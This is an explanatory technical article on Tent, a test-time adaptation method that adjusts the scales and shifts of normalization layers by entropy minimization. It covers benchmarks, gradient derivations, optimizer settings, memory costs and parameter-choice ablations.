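# Test-time adaptation by entropy minimization over the scale and shift parameters of normalization layers

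## The setting, normalization layers and prediction entropy

Test-time adaptation by entropy minimization adjusts a trained classifier while it is in use, when the only new data is a stream of unlabeled inputs. The model makes predictions, a loss function measures how uncertain they are, and gradient descent changes a small set of the model's parameters to reduce that uncertainty. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) described the version that much of the later work builds on. Tent, short for "test entropy", changes only a neural network's normalization layers, which bring the numbers inside the network back to a standard range.

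An image classifier on a vehicle may be trained on pictures from clear days and then have to classify pictures taken in fog. The fog lowers contrast and softens edges, but the correct labels stay the same. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) measured the effect of such changes in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 50 layers, misclassified 23.9% of the clean test photographs in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Under simulated fog, their figures give an average error of about 54% over five densities. The classifier on the vehicle must keep classifying pictures, but nobody there can label the foggy ones and the training images are not on the vehicle.

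### What each kind of adaptation requires

Researchers call the original training data "source" data and the data the model receives in use "target" data. The source model is the deployed model as its developers trained it. Wang and colleagues classify methods for adapting a model from source to target data by which data they need and when the loss applies.

| Setting | Source data | Target data | Loss during training | Loss during testing |
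|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | none | inputs and labels | supervised, on target | none |
| Domain adaptation | inputs and labels | inputs | supervised on source, plus a loss across both domains | none |
| Test-time training | inputs and labels | inputs | supervised and self-supervised, on source | self-supervised, on target |
| Fully test-time adaptation | none | inputs | none beyond the original training | unsupervised, on target |

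Fine-tuning would solve the fog problem if someone collected and labeled foggy pictures. Domain adaptation doesn't need labels for the foggy pictures, but it does need the clear ones, because it trains on both together to learn features that work for both. Both methods need foggy pictures before retraining begins, and the resulting model is again fixed.

Test-time training moves part of the learning into deployment. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a network both to name the object in a picture and to tell whether the picture had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The two tasks share the network's early layers. Rotation needs no human labels, so when a new picture arrives, gradient descent can lower the rotation loss on it (ten steps, on randomly cropped and flipped copies), which updates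 the shared layers before the network names the object. How much this helps depends on the side task. On a set of video frames, test-time training raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% with the network held fixed to 21.6%, but left accuracy on airplanes at 70.2%. Sun and colleagues note that rotation is a more meaningful task for dogs than for airplanes. The larger obstacle for an operator is that the original training must include the rotation task, and a finished classifier from a supplier has no branch for it.

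Fully test-time adaptation needs only the model and unlabeled target inputs. Wang and colleagues require that the model already be trained on the task, because adaptation provides no supervision; that it output probabilities, because the loss is a function of them; and that it be differentiable, so that gradient descent can be used. Ordinary deep classifiers meet all three conditions.

A company may ship a model without the source data it was trained on to save bandwidth, to protect the privacy of the people in the data, or because the data are worth money. Even when the data are available, processing them again during use may take too much computation. ImageNet's training set, for example, has 1.2 million images. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for conditions that keep changing, still gives privacy rules and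 bandwidth as the reasons for working without source data.

Maharana and colleagues also say that these methods address covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs x changes but the relation between input and label, p(y|x), stays the same. Their example is driving in fog or snow after training in clear weather. In a concept shift, the inputs look the same but the correct label changes, as when road-surface features that a model associates with "safe" in dry conditions come to mean "unsafe" in wet ones. A pure concept shift doesn't change the distribution of unlabeled inputs, so a method that uses only those inputs can't detect or correct it.

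### Normalization layers

Inside a convolutional network an image becomes a stack of channels, each a grid of numbers that records how strongly some learned pattern appears at each position. A normalization layer does two things to these numbers. It standardizes them,

x̂ = (x − μ) / σ,

where μ is a mean and σ a standard deviation (with a tiny constant added to the variance to avoid division by zero). Then it applies a scale and a shift,

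y = γ x̂ + β,

with one γ and one β for each channel. The normalization statistics μ and σ come from the data by plain averaging. The scale and shift parameters γ and β are learned: gradient descent sets them during training along with the network's other weights. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, added them because standardization alone restricts what a layer can represent. If γ equals the old standard deviation and β the old mean, the layer hands its input on unchanged, so the network loses nothing by having it.

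Normalization layers differ in which values they use to compute μ and σ. Wu and He (2018), in *Group Normalization*, index each value by its image in the batch (N), its channel (C) and its height and width position (H, W). Batch normalization averages over N, H and W separately for each channel, so all images in the batch contribute to the same mean. Layer normalization averages over C, H and W separately for each image. Group normalization also treats each image separately, but it divides the channels into groups (32 by default) and averages over H, W and the channels within each group. It is equivalent to layer normalization when there is only one group, and to instance normalization when each group contains one channel.

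As an illustration, suppose a layer receives 64 images, each with 256 channels of 14 by 14 positions.

| Layer | Numbers behind each mean | Means computed | Statistics kept from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 12,544 | 256 for the whole batch | yes |
| Layer normalization | 50,176 | 1 per image | no |
| Group normalization, 32 groups | 1,568 | 32 per image | no |
| Instance normalization | 196 | 256 per image | no |

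All four have 256 scales and 256 shifts in this example.

The last column of the table follows from the averaging over N. In batch normalization, the output for one image depends on the other images in its batch. Ioffe and Szegedy accept this during training, but in use they want the output to depend only on the input. They therefore fix μ and σ after training at values estimated from the training data. In common practice, the layer keeps a running estimate. *Spooky Action at a Distance* (2025), which formally defines all four layers, describes this estimate as an exponential moving average that gives recent batches more weight. Once μ and σ are fixed, the layer reduces to one fixed multiplication and one fixed addition per channel. Wu and He point out that such a layer no longer normalizes anything at test time. Layer, instance and group normalization need no stored values because they compute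 their statistics from the current image in both training and use.

Suppose a channel had mean 10 and standard deviation 4 on clear pictures, and fog changes these to 16 and 2. Normalizing with the stored statistics then gives the foggy values a mean of (16 − 10)/4 = 1.5 instead of 0 and a standard deviation of 2/4 = 0.5 instead of 1. The next layer was trained on inputs with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it and the layers after it now receive inputs unlike those they were trained on. Computing μ and σ from the foggy batch restores the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. This replacement, with no gradient step, is called test-time normalization, and Tent includes it. Layer and group normalization have no stored statistics to replace, but a network that uses them can still do badly in fog because its weights, scales and shifts were all learned from clear pictures.

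Statistics recomputed from a test batch are reliable only if the batch has enough images. Wu and He trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different batch sizes. With batch normalization, the error rose from 23.6% at 32 images per processor to 34.7% at 2, while group normalization gave 24.1% at both sizes. They varied the training batch, not the test batch, but they attribute the higher error to noisy estimates from too few images, and this explanation also applies to small test batches. Sun and colleagues chose group normalization because each of their test batches held only copies of a single image.

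### Prediction entropy

A classifier gives each input a list of probabilities, one per class, that add up to 1. The Shannon entropy of the list is

H(ŷ) = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where the sum runs over the classes c. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of classes, when every class is equally likely.

Suppose the vehicle's classifier has three classes, car, bus and truck. In clear weather it gives an image probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, with an entropy of about 0.11 (using natural logarithms). In fog it gives 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, with an entropy of about 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10. The maximum grows with the number of classes, to 2.30 for ten and 6.91 for a thousand, so a value such as 1.08 is hard to interpret without knowing the number of classes.

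The formula does not use the correct label, so it works on unlabeled data. This is also the weak point of the approach, because the entropy of the first picture would still be 0.11 if the picture actually showed a truck.

Two observations by Wang and colleagues suggest that minimizing prediction entropy could reduce errors. On CIFAR-100-C, a benchmark of small, artificially damaged pictures in 100 classes, predictions with lower entropy were wrong less often. Entropy also rose with the classification loss as the damage increased, so it could be used to estimate roughly, without labels, how far the data had moved from the training data. These correlations do not establish that lowering entropy will reduce errors. A more direct test is to adapt the model and compare the change in entropy with the change in loss. Wang and colleagues did this over the whole of CIFAR-100-C and found that both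 fell in most cases, with a rank correlation between the two changes of 0.22, where 1 would mean perfect agreement in order. This correlation is positive but weak, so a fall in entropy on a given input is poor evidence that the prediction has improved.

Entropy minimization comes from semi-supervised learning. In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, Grandvalet and Bengio added the entropy of predictions on unlabeled examples to a supervised loss, assuming that the classes are well separated. They chose the weight of the entropy term by cross-validation on labeled data, and the chosen weight was close to zero on a problem they built with uninformative unlabeled examples. Tent uses only the entropy term and has no labels at test time, so it lacks this safeguard against uninformative data.

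### The corruption benchmarks and mean corruption error

Most tests of these methods use pictures that a program has damaged in a controlled way. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
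- digital: contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type comes at five levels of severity, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same corruptions and severity levels to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so each holds 750,000 images. These images are 32 by 32 pixels and fall into 10 and 100 classes, respectively. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, and supply four more (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for choosing settings. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation*, count all 19 types and therefore list 950,000 images for each CIFAR set and 4.75 million for ImageNet-C. They also caution that synthetic corruptions may not mirror real-world shifts.

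Some corruptions are harder than others, and Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this with AlexNet, an early convolutional network, as the yardstick. For corruption type c, let E(s,c) be a model's error at severity s and A(s,c) that of AlexNet. The corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + … + A(5,c)],

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. For fog, ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 66%. AlexNet's average error in fog is 81.9%, and 66% of that gives the 54% of the opening example.

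An mCE is measured relative to AlexNet's errors, so it is not itself an error rate. ResNet-50's mCE is 76.7%, but converting its 15 values back in the same way gives an average error of about 61%. An mCE can also exceed 100%, as it does for SqueezeNet, a small network that scores 104.4%. Because a model can lower its mCE just by being more accurate on clean pictures, Hendrycks and Dietterich also report a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. ResNet-50's relative mCE is 105.0%, so corruption adds slightly more to its error than to AlexNet's.

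Papers on test-time adaptation often report plain error instead, which depends on the severity of the corruption. Wang and colleagues average over all five severity levels for ImageNet-C but report only the most severe level for CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. Sun and colleagues highlight the most severe level for both CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, so their ImageNet-C numbers cannot be compared directly with Wang and colleagues' numbers for Tent.

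## The update step by step

Tent consists of a setup, which runs once, and a loop, which runs on every test batch.

### Setup and loop

The pseudocode below follows Wang and colleagues' paper and the *tent.py* file on GitHub, a copy of their implementation that also handles group and layer normalization.

```
SETUP, once
  freeze every parameter of the source model
  P = empty list
  for each normalization layer:
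      unfreeze its scale and shift, and add both to P
      if the layer is batch normalization:
          delete its stored mean and variance
  create an optimizer for the parameters in P
  save a copy of model and optimizer (only if resets may follow)

LOOP, for each test batch of B inputs
  z = model(batch)               # forward pass with batch statistics
  output the class with the largest z, for each input
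  p = softmax(z)
  L = -(1/B) * sum of p * ln(p) over all inputs and classes
  g = gradient of L for the parameters in P      # backward pass
  P = optimizer_step(P, g)       # plain descent: P - rate * g
```

The logits z are the raw class scores that a classifier computes before softmax turns them into probabilities. Because the setup deletes the stored statistics, the forward pass already includes test-time normalization. The GitHub copy has a compatibility check that requires at least one batch-normalization layer, so a network with only layer normalization fails it, although the rest of the code can adapt such a network.

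The code also puts the whole model into PyTorch's training mode. A user asked in 2023, on the official repository's GitHub Issues page, why it does this to the entire model and not just to the batch-normalization layers. In training mode, dropout sets random activations to zero, which makes the predictions noisier. ResNet-50 has no dropout. Implementers whose networks do can switch the dropout layers back to evaluation mode without affecting batch normalization, which uses the current batch in either mode when it has no stored statistics.

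The model makes its predictions in the forward pass, before the update, so by default each update affects only later batches. Wang and colleagues chose this order to save computation, since predicting the current batch again with the new parameters would take a second forward pass. The first batch therefore gets exactly the same predictions as it would from test-time normalization, and comparing the two methods on a single batch should give identical outputs. Every forward call in the code triggers an update, so even a warm-up call with blank images changes the model.

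The loss averages entropy over the batch because, as Wang and colleagues point out, minimizing the entropy of one prediction has a trivial solution, giving all the probability to the class that is already most likely. All images in a batch share the same scales and shifts, so an update has to lower the average entropy of the whole batch. This makes the trivial solution harder to reach but doesn't rule it out, because a model that gives every image the same label with full confidence also has zero entropy.

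### The gradient of the entropy

The backward pass starts with the effect of each logit on the entropy. For one input with logits z(1), z(2) and so on, the softmax gives class c the probability

p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(j)).

Raising z(k) raises p(k) and takes probability from every other class:

∂p(k)/∂z(k) = p(k) [1 − p(k)], and ∂p(c)/∂z(k) = −p(c) p(k) for c ≠ k.

The entropy H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c) changes with each probability at the rate

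∂H/∂p(c) = −[ln p(c) + 1].

Multiplying the two and adding over all classes gives

∂H/∂z(k) = −p(k) [ln p(k) + 1] + p(k) Σ p(c) [ln p(c) + 1].

The sum on the right equals 1 − H, because Σ p(c) ln p(c) is −H and the probabilities add up to 1. The two terms without a logarithm cancel, which leaves

∂H/∂z(k) = −p(k) [ln p(k) + H].

If the vehicle's three-class classifier gives a foggy picture the logits 2, 1 and 0, the entropy of its prediction is 0.832.

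| Class | Logit | Probability | ln p + H | Gradient ∂H/∂z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 2 | 0.665 | 0.425 | −0.283 |
| bus | 1 | 0.245 | −0.575 | 0.141 |
| truck | 0 | 0.090 | −1.575 | 0.142 |

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the logit for car and lowers the other two by nearly equal amounts. The gradient's three components add up to zero because adding the same number to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged.

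The sign of each component depends on whether p(k) is above or below exp(−H), which is 0.435 here. More than one class can be above this threshold. With probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 for car, bus and truck, the threshold is 0.339 and the gradient is −0.066, −0.011 and 0.076. Descent then raises the logits of car and bus and lowers that of truck, but it raises car more than bus, so the gap between them widens. An entropy step on the logits of a single input always moves the leading class further ahead of each of the others.

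If the first picture shows a bus, the step lowers the logit of the correct class. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this its main objection to entropy minimization. The researchers studied CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with short text descriptions of the classes, on artificially damaged images. In many of CLIP's errors, the correct class scored only slightly below the class it chose. They argue that such errors can still be corrected, but that sharpening the prediction prevents this. They found these cases using the true labels, which an operator doesn't have during use.

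### From the logits to a scale and a shift

Tent can't move the logits directly. It has to reach them through the scales γ and shifts β, and the chain rule supplies the gradients. A channel's output is y = γ x̂ + β, so

∂L/∂γ = Σ (∂L/∂y) x̂, and ∂L/∂β = Σ ∂L/∂y,

where both sums run over all images in the batch and all positions in the channel. The gradient for the shift adds up how much the loss would change if every output rose by the same amount. For the scale, each term also carries the standardized input x̂ as a weight, so positions where the channel responds unusually strongly or weakly count most.

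Suppose the last normalization layer has a single channel with one position, and the weights after it turn its output y into the logits 2y, y and 0. Let γ be 0.5 and β be 0. An image with x̂ = 2 gives y = 1 and therefore the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the table. Working back from them,

∂H/∂y = 2 × (−0.2826) + 1 × 0.1408 + 0 × 0.1418 = −0.4244,

∂H/∂γ = −0.4244 × 2 = −0.8488, and ∂H/∂β = −0.4244.

With a learning rate of 0.1, far larger than Tent uses, descent on this one image gives

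γ = 0.5 + 0.0849 = 0.5849 and β = 0 + 0.0424 = 0.0424.

If the model processed the same image again, y would be 1.212 and the logits 2.424, 1.212 and 0. The probability of car would rise from 0.665 to 0.721, and the entropy would fall from 0.832 to 0.742. The classification loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, would fall from 0.41 to 0.33 if the image shows a car but rise from 1.41 to 1.54 if it shows a bus.

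Suppose the batch also contains a second image with x̂ = −1, which gives y = −0.5 and logits of −1, −0.5 and 0. The model then favors truck with probability 0.506. Here ∂H/∂y is 0.295, so the gradient is −0.295 for the scale and 0.295 for the shift. A larger scale makes both predictions more certain because it moves the two images' outputs further from zero in opposite directions. A higher β makes the first prediction more certain but the second less so. Averaged over the two images, the gradient is therefore −0.572 for the scale and −0.065 for the shift. Sharing the parameters across images in this way protects against the trivial solution, but if nearly every image in the batch leaned toward car, their shift gradients would add up instead of canceling.

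A real network repeats this calculation in every normalization layer. The backward pass carries the gradient from the logits through the frozen weights to the normalization layer nearest the input. With batch statistics, the gradient also has to pass through μ and σ, because a change in one image's activations shifts the mean and standard deviation for the whole batch.

In the Tent paper, Wang and colleagues' diagram of the two steps has a sign error. It shows the update as γ ← γ + ∂H/∂γ and β ← β + ∂H/∂β, with no learning rate. Implemented as printed, this update raises the entropy. In the one-image example, a plus sign with the same learning rate of 0.1 would raise it from 0.832 to 0.920. The Tent code passes the gradient to a standard optimizer, which subtracts it, and the survey by Maharana and colleagues writes the rule with a learning rate and a minus sign.

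### Why very confident predictions contribute little

The gradient −p(k) [ln p(k) + H] goes to zero as one probability approaches 1. For the leading class, both ln p(k) and H go to zero. For every other class, p(k) goes to zero faster than ln p(k) grows in magnitude. With two classes and a leading probability p, the gradient for the leading logit simplifies to −p(1 − p) ln[p / (1 − p)], which gives the following sizes.

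| Probability of leading class | Entropy | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.097 |
| 0.82 | 0.471 | 0.224 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.045 |
| 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.007 |

The gradient is also zero when both classes are equally likely, because there is no leading class to favor. Its magnitude peaks when the leading class has a probability of about 0.82, a value that *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (Mummadi et al., 2021) gives for the two-class case. When that probability is 0.999, the gradient with respect to the logits is about 3% of its peak size.

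Mummadi and colleagues regard this as a defect. As adaptation proceeds, more and more predictions pass the peak, and the images that remain near it dominate the updates. The most confident predictions are the most trustworthy source of supervision, in their view, and entropy minimization hardly uses them. Their alternative for the leading class c* is the loss

−z(c*) + ln Σ exp(z(i)), with the sum over the other classes only,

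whose gradient for the leading logit is −1 at any level of confidence. A gradient that never fades brings its own problem, because the loss has no lower bound and the logits can keep growing unless the model's design prevents it. It also gives a barely leading class, which is more often wrong, the same pull as a certain one. For this reason they propose a second version that weights the classes by their probabilities, which makes the gradient small for uncertain inputs. They report better adaptation than with entropy, especially on severe corruptions.

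The fading gradient is also useful because Tent stops sharpening predictions that are already nearly certain, which need no further sharpening, without an explicit rule. Whether this helps or hurts depends on whether the model is mostly right about the images it classifies with middling confidence.

### The original optimizer settings

For ImageNet, Wang and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 0.00025. For the other datasets they used Adam, a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.001. They kept most settings from the source model's training but reduced the batch size to save memory, and the learning rate by the same factor. A rate of 0.001 for batches of 256, for example, would become 0.00025 for batches of 64.

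These rates are much smaller than the 0.1 in the worked example. At 0.00025, the first step would raise the example's scale from 0.5 to only about 0.5002, so adaptation takes many steps. One pass over the 50,000 images of a single ImageNet-C corruption at one severity takes 782 updates, while 10,000 CIFAR images take 79. On such a short stream, the model has barely changed when it predicts the early batches.

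The two optimizers turn the same gradient into different steps. SGD with momentum adds a decaying sum of earlier gradients to the current one. With a momentum of 0.9, a common value, a gradient still has about a third of its initial weight ten batches later. Adam also averages past gradients, but it divides each parameter's average by a running measure of how large that parameter's gradients have been. Its first step moves every parameter by roughly the learning rate, so in the one-image example γ and β would both rise by about 0.001, although the gradient for γ is twice as large. Because of this division, Adam can keep taking noticeable steps when all gradients have become small. It can't restore the balance between confident and uncertain images, because it receives only the average of their gradients.

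Momentum accounts for part of Tent's gain in at least one test. *DomainAdaptor* (2023) reports an ablation of Tent on PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Accuracy was 83.53% when Tent used momentum and carried its updates into later batches, 80.79% or 81.42% without one of the two, and 80.44% with recomputed statistics alone. A single step from the source parameters without momentum thus adds little. The GitHub copy saves the optimizer along with the model because restoring only the scales and shifts would let momentum from the old data affect the next update.

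Later studies often keep the basic procedure when they use Tent as a baseline. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), for example, describes the same single update per batch on the mean entropy, with CIFAR-10-C as the test data. The numerical settings are harder to reuse because Wang and colleagues chose them for shuffled benchmark data and particular networks, and an operator with a different model has no labels to check them against.

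### Computation and memory

Without adaptation, a model needs one forward pass per input, and Tent adds a backward pass. Niu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes*, measured the extra time on ViT-Base, a vision transformer with layer normalization. On one consumer graphics card, 50,000 images took 119 seconds without adaptation and 259 seconds with Tent, about 2.2 times as long. MEMO, which adapts to each image separately using many altered copies of it, took 40,428 seconds, more than eleven hours.

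*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes Tent as a simple method that uses few computing resources. Tent does take less computing time than methods such as MEMO, but in measurements by Niu and colleagues, its memory use grew much faster with batch size than the unadapted model's.

| Images per batch | No adaptation (MB) | Tent (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 346 | 426 |
| 8 | 398 | 948 |
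| 16 | 458 | 1,550 |
| 32 | 579 | 2,756 |
| 64 | 819 | 5,165 |

Each additional image adds about 7.5 MB without adaptation and 75 MB with Tent. The extra memory holds activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass. The scales and shifts take up little memory because they make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. A model that only predicts can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them. The gradient for γ contains x̂, so a model that adapts its scales must keep x̂ for every image, channel and position until the backward pass reaches that layer. In the earlier example of a layer with 64 images, 256 channels and 14 by 14 positions, adapting 512 parameters requires keeping 3.2 million activations, about 13 MB at four bytes each.

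Song, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *EcoTTA*, use a linear layer to show why freezing a layer can save memory. Passing the gradient back to the layer's input requires only the layer's weights, but computing a gradient for those weights also requires the input from the forward pass. A frozen layer can therefore discard its input, but Tent trains normalization layers throughout the network and must store the input to each one. By their count of parameters and activations, ResNet-50 takes 91 MB without adaptation, and test-time normalization adds nothing. Tent takes 925 MB on CIFAR-10-C and 1,486 MB on ImageNet-C. For comparison, they cite a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, with 512 MB.

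Sources disagree about how much memory Tent saves by training so few parameters. According to *FoCTTA* (2025), updating only the batch-normalization layers reduces the activations to store. Song and colleagues' figures also suggest a saving. They give about 2,066 MB on CIFAR-10-C for CoTTA, which updates the whole network. Bhatia and Dangel (2024), in *Lowering PyTorch's Memory Consumption for Selective Differentiation*, found no memory saving in practice. Using PyTorch 2.2.1 and batches of 64 images, they measured a peak of 7.83 GiB for ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, whether all parameters were trainable or only those in the normalization layers. Training only the normalization layers did cut the time for a forward and backward pass from 0.45 to 0.37 seconds.

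The cause was PyTorch, which in that version kept the input of a convolution even when its weights were frozen. Replacing the convolutions with versions that discard the input barely helped, because the activation functions before them stored the same numbers. Bhatia and Dangel then also replaced the activation functions with a version that stores only which values were positive, and memory fell by a third, to 5.24 GiB, without slowing the computation. The memory reduction described in FoCTTA is therefore possible in principle, but an operator shouldn't count on it without measuring the actual system. Published figures also vary with what they include. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022), which introduced the variant EATA, reports 5,675 MB for Tent on ResNet-50 with batches of 64, almost four times Song and colleagues' figure for ImageNet-C.

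EATA adapts on only some of the images in each batch to save computation. Setting the loss of the skipped images to zero doesn't shorten the backward pass, because PyTorch still computes gradients for the full batch. The EATA paper gets its speed-up by running a forward pass on all images, then a second forward pass and a backward pass on only the selected ones.

With layer or group normalization, an operator can avoid most of the extra memory. These layers treat each image separately, so the gradient of the batch's mean entropy is the average of the gradients for single images. The model can process one image at a time, add up the gradients and update after the 64th. *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction* (2023) tested this on a vision transformer with ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. Memory fell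 from 6.36 GB to 0.44 GB, and the error stayed at 53.3%. This doesn't work with batch normalization, because its statistics depend on all the images in the batch.

Wang and colleagues suggest that computation could also be reduced by defining the loss on an intermediate layer, so that an update would need only part of the model. Their own loss depends on the final predictions, so every update requires a pass through the full model. They don't specify what an intermediate loss would be.

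Some deployed models can't perform a backward pass, so they are exceptions to Wang and colleagues' claim about Tent that "If the model can be run, it can be adapted." Niu and colleagues describe two such cases. Many devices run quantized models, which store numbers in 8 bits or fewer, and the rounding has no useful gradient. Some specialized chips have the parameters built into the hardware, so they can't be changed. Niu and colleagues' method leaves the parameters alone and uses only forward passes to search for a small addition to the model's input. It uses 832 MB of memory, compared with 5,165 MB for Tent, but the full version makes 28 forward passes per image and takes 3,386 seconds for the 50,000 images. It also needs statistics from a small set of source-like images (32 are enough for ImageNet), so it falls outside fully test-time adaptation.

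## Which parameters to update, and why scale and shift

Wang and colleagues chose to update only scales and shifts at test time, although gradient descent could lower prediction entropy by changing any weight in the network. Earlier methods that minimized entropy during training updated all the weights, and Wang and colleagues call this a natural choice for test time too. Later experiments support their decision to update only scales and shifts for some networks and losses and contradict it for others.

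### The case for scale and shift

In fully test-time adaptation, the source data are unavailable, so the model's weights are the only remaining record of them. An update that damages the weights destroys part of that record, which cannot be rebuilt without the source data.

Second, Wang and colleagues expect gradient descent over all the weights of a deep network to be too sensitive and inefficient for use at test time, because the network is a nonlinear function of millions of weights. The unsupervised loss adds to the risk because entropy can fall when an update turns correct predictions into confident wrong ones, whereas a supervised loss would rise. Updating more weights gives gradient descent more ways to lower entropy without improving accuracy.

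Updating only the scales and shifts limits both risks, because there are few of them and each acts linearly on a single channel. The normalization layers already contain them, so the model needs no new parts. ResNet-50 has one scale and one shift for each channel of its 53 batch-normalization layers.

| Part of ResNet-50 | Channels per block | Blocks | Channels on the shortcut | Total channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
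| First layer | – | – | – | 64 |
| Stage 1 | 64 + 64 + 256 | 3 | 256 | 1,408 |
| Stage 2 | 128 + 128 + 512 | 4 | 512 | 3,584 |
| Stage 3 | 256 + 256 + 1,024 | 6 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| Stage 4 | 512 + 512 + 2,048 | 3 | 2,048 | 11,264 |

The 26,560 channels have one scale and one shift each, for a total of 53,120 parameters, about 0.2% of the network's 26 million. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) lists 5.3k for the same network, apparently a tenfold error. The final layer, which turns 2,048 features into 1,000 class scores, has about 2 million weights, 39 times the number of scales and shifts. At four bytes per number, a backup of the scales and shifts takes 0.2 MB, compared with about 100 MB for the whole model.

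In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm* (2020), Frankle, Schwab and Morcos trained only the scales and shifts of a network, left all other weights at their random starting values, and still obtained classifiers far better than chance. This shows how much these few parameters can express, but the training used labels, so the result doesn't establish that entropy minimization will find good values for them.

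The scale and shift act linearly only within their own layer. A change to a scale in an early layer passes through every later activation function, so the class probabilities depend on that scale nonlinearly. The scales and shifts are also part of the network's record of the source data, because they were learned from it. Restricting the update to them therefore limits the damage to that record but does not prevent it. Rusak and colleagues measured this damage by adapting the scales and shifts of ResNet-50 to ImageNet-C with entropy minimization, restoring normalization statistics suited to clean images, and testing the network on clean ImageNet. Accuracy was 74.2% before adaptation. It averaged 74.3% after adaptation to the mildest corruptions and 68.0% after adaptation to the most severe ones.

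There is better evidence that the adapted scales and shifts also work on images that weren't used for the updates. Wang and colleagues adapted on one set of corrupted CIFAR-100 images and tested on another. The error was 34.2%, compared with 37.3% when they adapted offline on the test images themselves. The first set was larger, and when they cut it to the same size as the test set, the two errors differed by less than 0.1 points.

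### Ablations on convolutional networks

Wang and colleagues compared several choices of parameters but reported the results only in words. Updating all the weights never improved on the source model. Updating only the last layer could help at first, but further optimization made the results worse. Updating the scales and shifts without recomputing the normalization statistics gave higher error than the full method, and sometimes did no better than test-time normalization or training on the model's own predicted labels.

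The last layer does well and then degrades, possibly because gradient descent can keep lowering the loss by enlarging the logits, without correcting any errors. For example, multiplying all the layer's weights and biases by 2 doubles every logit. For the vehicle classifier's logits of 2, 1 and 0, this lowers the entropy from 0.832 to 0.441 but leaves the predicted class unchanged. Scales and shifts in earlier layers can also enlarge the logits, but only through the features, which all classes share.

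Rusak and colleagues give figures for a similar comparison, with a different loss. Their robust pseudo-labeling treats the model's most probable class as the correct label and then minimizes

(1 − p^q) / q,

where p is the probability of that class and q lies between 0 and 1. Near q = 0 this approaches the usual classification loss, −ln p. A larger q weakens the pull of labels to which the model gives a low probability, and many of those labels are wrong. The network was ResNet-50, and the data were the four ImageNet-C corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich set aside for choosing settings.

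| Updated part | Parameters | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 69.5% |
| Last layer | 2 million | 60.2% |
| All weights | 22.6 million | 51.5% |
| Scales and shifts | 53,120 | 48.9% |

Updating the scales and shifts works best here too, by 2.6 points. Results varied far less than that across three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for the best result. But updating all the weights still lowered the mCE by 18 points, which is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that it never helps. The loss and the tuning may each explain part of the disagreement. Rusak and colleagues searched for a good learning rate and number of passes over the data, and they note that their methods degrade when adaptation runs for too many passes. Updating all the weights is probably less stable than updating only the scales and shifts, and an operator without labels can't search for the settings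 that make it work.

Updating the last layer worked worst even though it has 39 times as many parameters as the scales and shifts, so the number of parameters can't be all that matters. Scales and shifts occur throughout the network, including the early layers where noise and blur first distort the channels, whereas an updated last layer still receives distorted features.

The type of normalization also matters. On CIFAR-10-C, Rusak and colleagues compared two versions of a small residual network. Entropy minimization cut the error of the version with batch normalization from 25.8% to 13.1%. The version with group normalization started at 18.6%, and adaptation reduced that to 18.0% at best. Both versions have scales and shifts to train, but only the batch normalization version also gains from recomputed statistics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trained parameters. Still,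 results for batch normalization don't reliably predict what the same update will achieve in a network without it.

### Cases in which more weights helped

The clearest result against the restriction comes from the Tent paper. It used VisDA-C, a 12-class object benchmark whose source images are renderings of 3D models and whose target images show real scenes. A ResNet-50 trained on the renderings misclassified 56.1% of the real images. Tent lowered the error to 45.6%, and updating every layer except the final classifier lowered it to 39.6%. Wang and colleagues took this choice of layers from SHOT, which adapts without source data and usually trains for several epochs. They attribute the difference to the size of the domain gap, for which updating only scales and shifts was reliable but not expressive enough.

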